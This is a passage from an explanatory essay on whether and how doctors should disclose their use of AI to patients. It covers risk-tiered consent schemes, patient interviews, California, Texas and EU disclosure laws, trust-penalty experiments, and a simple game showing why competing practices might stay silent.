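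Legal practice does not go that far. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that there is little case law and the doctrine does not necessarily require doctors to tell patients they use AI in most cases, though there are exceptions. A court might also ask whether a reasonable patient would still object after hearing what the software does.

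Mello and colleagues would base disclosure on how much risk a tool poses to the patient and whether the patient could do anything with the information. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, they think disclosing every tool is impractical and not always good for patients, because it could overwhelm them and erode trust. Doctors seldom mention the software that reads heart tracings or the reference summaries they look up, although both affect treatment.

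Some invented cases show how these criteria might work. A clinic need not mention software that predicts which patients will miss an appointment, because it can do little harm and gives patients little to act on. The clinic should mention software that suggests whether a lump needs a biopsy, because an error could be serious and the patient could ask for another opinion. An ambient scribe is less likely to cause physical harm, but a patient can easily refuse it, which is a good reason to ask.

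The criteria conflict when the risk is high and the patient can't act. For example, a patient in intensive care could die if an AI alarm fails to warn staff of sepsis, but an unconscious patient can't act on a notice about the alarm. Testing the alarm would protect that patient better than any form of disclosure.

Stein and colleagues combine their minimum notice with a similar scale of risk. They call the lowest level "disclosure", in a narrower sense than usual:

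| Level | What happens | Familiar example | AI it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The clinic gives a general written notice, and the patient need not respond | Routine diagnosis and treatment | Reliable, low-risk tools with well-protected data |
| Assent | Staff tell the patient about the tool, and the patient agrees or refuses | A physical examination | Tools of moderate risk, such as ambient scribes |
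| Informed consent | The doctor discusses risks, benefits and alternatives, and the patient decides | Surgery | Less reliable or autonomous tools, or tools that doctors are prone to follow without checking |

AI scribes belong in the middle because they record sensitive conversations and can put mistakes in a patient's notes. Patients who refuse one lose little, since the doctor can write the notes. But a patient who refuses a chatbot proven to make psychotherapy for depression more effective might be worse off, so Stein and colleagues want a full discussion of the risks.

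They also count overreliance on software as a risk. By this reasoning, an eye doctor who reads a scan before seeing the software's diagnosis may owe the patient less explanation than one who sees the diagnosis first. But patients in the German experiments trusted the more careful doctor more, so the doctor who reads the scan first would also lose the least trust by explaining.

Stein and colleagues let each health system grade the risk of the AI tools it uses, but a health system may prefer low grades because they mean less paperwork and fewer refusals. Patients might also reasonably conclude that a clinic uses no other AI tools if it tells them about only the riskier ones.

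The approach also goes against the wishes of the 56% who want to hear about AI in scheduling. That may be defensible, since it was easy for them to say yes. The council members' answers are a more serious problem for Mello and colleagues' second criterion, because the members wanted information whether or not they could act on it. People may value knowing what happens to them for its own sake.

### Treat AI as the doctor's own tool

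Some patients think doctors don't need to mention AI at all. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews and focus groups held with 16 patients and 11 physicians in Belgium between October and December 2025. The researchers asked participants to imagine software that helps doctors interpret scans and avoid unnecessary biopsies.

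One patient saw no benefit in knowing that the doctor used AI: "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." He said he trusted the physician, and compared him to a plumber, whose tools he wouldn't ask about either. On this view, the doctor owes the patient a good decision and takes responsibility for it, but doesn't need to say whether a textbook, a colleague or a computer helped in making it.

Some of the physicians agreed. A urologist said doctors give patients the main reasoning and leave out discussions that could unsettle them, and a radiologist feared that mentioning AI would make reports less clear. Several worried about false alarms. Software designed to miss as few cancers as possible also marks many harmless spots, and a patient who learns of every mark may become anxious or have needless tests.

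Other participants disagreed. One man, in the same focus group as the man who mentioned a plumber, wanted patients to know about AI so that they could decide whether to trust it and whether to go ahead with a procedure. Another participant wanted to know when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. Some physicians considered disclosure part of respecting patients' autonomy, particularly when AI contributes to a decision.

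A customer can see whether a plumber has fixed a dripping tap, but patients often can't tell whether a doctor chose the right treatment, so they have more reason to care how the doctor chose it. The risk of false alarms is a good reason not to give patients the software's raw output, but a doctor can mention the software without describing every spot it marked.

Koshmanova and colleagues also surveyed 51 men with prostate cancer. About 71% agreed that AI could improve diagnosis, but only 45% wanted it used in their own diagnosis. Another 45% were unsure, and 10% did not want it. With so many undecided, a doctor can't safely assume that patients regard AI as just another instrument. But the sample was small and came from one hospital, and the survey described a hypothetical tool.

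In reply to the argument that doctors don't announce other forms of help, Stein and colleagues say that AI is harder to explain, often lacks consistent proof of benefit, typically prompts an action instead of giving information, and usually reaches doctors without their asking for it. These differences matter more for an alert that appears unrequested than for a chatbot that a doctor asks about a rare side effect, which is closer to calling a colleague. Patients may still see asking a chatbot and calling a colleague differently, since participants in the 2013 experiments by Shaffer and colleagues minded a doctor using a computer aid but not a doctor consulting an expert.

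The case for not telling patients is strongest when the doctor has already formed a judgement and uses AI to look up a fact or check for something missed. If the AI produces the diagnosis and the doctor merely approves it, calling it the doctor's tool would mislead the patient about where the diagnosis came from. The case for not telling patients also doesn't justify denying the use of AI when a patient asks.

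### What the law requires

California, Texas and the European Union have each written a duty to tell people about AI, but the three differ in what they cover:

| Law | Date it applies | What it covers | A doctor's private question to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | 1 January 2025 | AI-generated messages about a patient's health | Not covered |
| Texas SB 1188 | 1 September 2025 | AI for diagnosis, including advice on treatment from a patient's record | Probably covered if it concerns that patient's diagnosis or treatment |
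| Texas HB 149 | 1 January 2026 | AI used in relation to a health care service or treatment | Unclear |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | 2 December 2027 | Decisions about people that involve certain high-risk systems | Probably not covered |

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) requires a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human in letters, emails, chats, calls and videos that generative AI produces for patients. The disclaimer goes at the beginning of an email and at both the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments or bills are exempt.

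The law also exempts any message that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. In the live pilots of AI-drafted replies, doctors nearly always edited the drafts before sending them, so few of those patients would have received a disclaimer under this law. The exemption gives clinics a good reason to check messages, which protects patients from errors, but it does little for patients who want to know whether AI was used.

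Doctors in California have no general duty to tell patients when they consult AI about a diagnosis. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the bill AB 1979 states that the Medical Practice Act does not require specific notifications to patients about AI, though privacy laws may apply, for example when a doctor records a visit. AB 1979, as amended in April 2026, would forbid clinics to base a clinical decision solely on software. Another bill, AB 2575, would require detailed notices about such software, including its known risks and the data behind it, but the board's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of that bill describes notices for the professionals who use the software, not for their patients.

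The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* goes further, requiring practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnostic purposes. These purposes include recommendations on a diagnosis or course of treatment based on a patient's medical record, and the act makes no exception for tools that only the doctor sees. A doctor who pastes a patient's test results into a chatbot and asks what is wrong should therefore tell the patient. A general question about the usual dose of a drug is harder to classify, especially since the rule belongs to a chapter on electronic health records.

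The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* notes that the act doesn't specify how doctors must disclose their use of AI. A line on a form might be enough. Civil penalties can reach $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one, and regulators can suspend the licence of someone who breaks the law three or more times.

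HB 149 is broader but oddly worded. Its text, in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), requires providers who use AI in relation to a service or treatment to give patients a disclosure by the day the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The content of the disclosure comes from a rule that requires government agencies to tell people they are "interacting with" an AI system. That statement would be false for a patient whose doctor privately consulted a chatbot. Courts could read the section as covering any use of AI in treatment, or only AI that patients interact with themselves.

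Only the state's attorney general can bring a case under HB 149, though licensing agencies can impose follow-up sanctions. Offenders first get 60 days to fix the violation. The disclosure must be clear and conspicuous, but a provider can give it through a link to a web page.

In Europe, Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires organisations to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about them. The duty applies to systems listed in Annex III of the act, which include software for triaging emergency patients. Software that reads scans usually counts as high-risk because it is a regulated medical device, and the article does not cover such devices. A hospital could therefore use high-risk AI on a patient's scan without having to tell the patient under this article, though data protection or national law might still require disclosure.

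This limited duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier delayed it, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. The new date for systems on the list is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Most obligations for AI within regulated products now start on 2 August 2028.

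### Whether being found out costs more than telling

Where the law lets doctors decide whether to tell patients that they use AI, doctors may consider what happens if they say nothing and a patient finds out. If patients lose much more trust when they find out on their own than when their doctor tells them, telling them could be safer even for a doctor who cares only about reputation.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, of the University of Arizona, studied how disclosing AI use affects trust outside medicine. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In every experiment, participants trusted people less if they disclosed using AI for a task than if they did not.

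*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor dropped by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still dropped when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the result.

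By comparison, ratings of doctors' trustworthiness fell by only 6% to 7% in the 2025 advertisement study. Percentages from different rating scales are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign here that doctors lose an unusually large amount of trust. Patients may assume that a doctor's training and licence still matter when the doctor uses AI.

Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell most steeply when someone else revealed the AI use. In Ober's article, Schilke calls this "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". The researchers conclude that it may be better to be upfront.

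This advice holds only if discovery is likely enough. Let T be the trust a doctor loses by telling patients, E the trust lost if they find out some other way, and p the chance that they do. Silence costs p × E on average, so telling is the better choice for the doctor's reputation when

p × E > T, or p > T / E.

If being found out reduces trust twice as much as telling patients does, then telling them preserves more trust on average only when the chance of discovery is above 50%. If being found out reduces trust five times as much, the threshold is 20%.

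Patients are likely to find out about some uses of AI. They may notice a microphone on the desk or stock phrases in a message, or read in the local paper that the clinic has bought new software. But nobody at an appointment can tell that the doctor asked a chatbot a question the evening before. AI detectors look for signs of machine writing in text such as letters, so they can't show whether a chatbot influenced the choice of a drug. Patients would more likely learn of that kind of private use through a lawsuit, a data leak or a colleague who mentions it. Fear of being found out therefore gives most doctors little reason to disclose it.

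The experiments also may not predict how patients would react if a doctor's use of AI were exposed. *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*, from the journal that published the research, lists supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, creatives and investment funds among the people and organisations that participants judged, but no doctors. Schilke and Reimann mention health care only as a field where a small loss of trust can do damage.

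Patients who discover that their doctor used AI without telling them might react more strongly than students who catch a professor using it to grade essays, because their health is at stake and they expect candour from a doctor. They might also react less strongly if the doctor had never hidden anything and the treatment had worked. A patient could conclude that the doctor was being thorough, whereas a student may suspect the professor of laziness. A simple experiment could compare patients who hear about AI from their doctor, those who hear about it later from someone else, and those who never hear about it. It should also separate doctors who said nothing from doctors who denied using AI.

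### Why doctors have a reason to stay silent

Suppose two practices in a town both use AI and compete for 100 new patients. If both tell patients about it, or neither does, each gets 50. If only one tells them, ten patients who would have chosen it go to the other practice. The number of new patients for one of the practices is then:

| | The other practice tells patients | The other practice stays silent |
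|---|---|---|
| **This practice tells patients** | 50 | 40 |
| **This practice stays silent** | 60 | 50 |

A practice gets ten more patients if it doesn't tell them it uses AI, whatever the other practice does, so both have a reason to stay silent. If both told patients, each would still get 50, and the patients would know about the AI. Patients who leave an honest practice gain nothing, because they end up with a doctor who uses AI without saying so.

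In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann warn of the same danger for organisations in general. They say the penalty can lead people to hide their use of AI and can punish those who follow the rules, even when their work is just as good.

A rule that binds every doctor could remove the advantage of staying silent about AI, even if patients still dislike it. *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, an article by Schilke and Reimann for the Mexican business school EGADE, reports that people lose trust whether disclosure is voluntary or mandatory, and that describing AI as "just a tool" does not prevent this loss. But if both practices in the town have to tell patients that they use AI, neither loses patients to the other by doing so. Both could still lose patients to a doctor who doesn't use AI, which is fair if that is what those patients want.

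The rule would also change what patients can infer when a doctor doesn't mention AI. At present, that doctor may or may not use it. If every doctor who used AI had to say so, patients could take silence to mean that the doctor didn't use it. A patient who then discovered otherwise would also learn that the doctor had broken the rule, and would probably lose more trust in the doctor than they would without the rule.

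Over time, a general rule might even reduce the penalty. In their follow-up, Schilke and Reimann found that people have less trust in those who disclose using AI partly because it seems untypical of how the work is done. Patients who heard about AI from most of their doctors would have less reason to see it as untypical. But people also saw less commitment and authenticity in someone who used AI, and learning that every doctor uses it might not change that. A doctor who explains who makes the decision may ease those concerns more than a standard notice would.

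A disclosure rule won't work if doctors can safely ignore it. If Texas caught one in a hundred deliberate violations of SB 1188 and always imposed the maximum penalty of $25,000, the expected cost of a violation would be $250, which is probably less than ten new patients are worth to a practice. The threat to a doctor's licence may be a stronger deterrent, but regulators still have to discover the violations. Schilke and Reimann recommend using AI detectors to enforce mandatory disclosure, but these are of little use for detecting a doctor's private questions to a chatbot. If doctors consulted AI only through systems that log each question in the patient's file, an inspector could compare the log with what the patient was told.

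A binding rule could also do harm. Some doctors would give up useful software to avoid disclosing it, and their patients would lose whatever protection it offered against mistakes. Others would switch to uses that the rule doesn't cover. A rule covering only diagnosis, for instance, would let practices stay silent about AI scribes, which 72% of Americans want to be told about. A rule covering every use of AI would produce long notices that few people read. Lawmakers could limit this problem by requiring one short notice, worded the same everywhere, and a conversation only when AI contributes to a diagnosis or treatment. The standard wording would also prevent clinics from attracting patients with vaguer notices than their competitors use.
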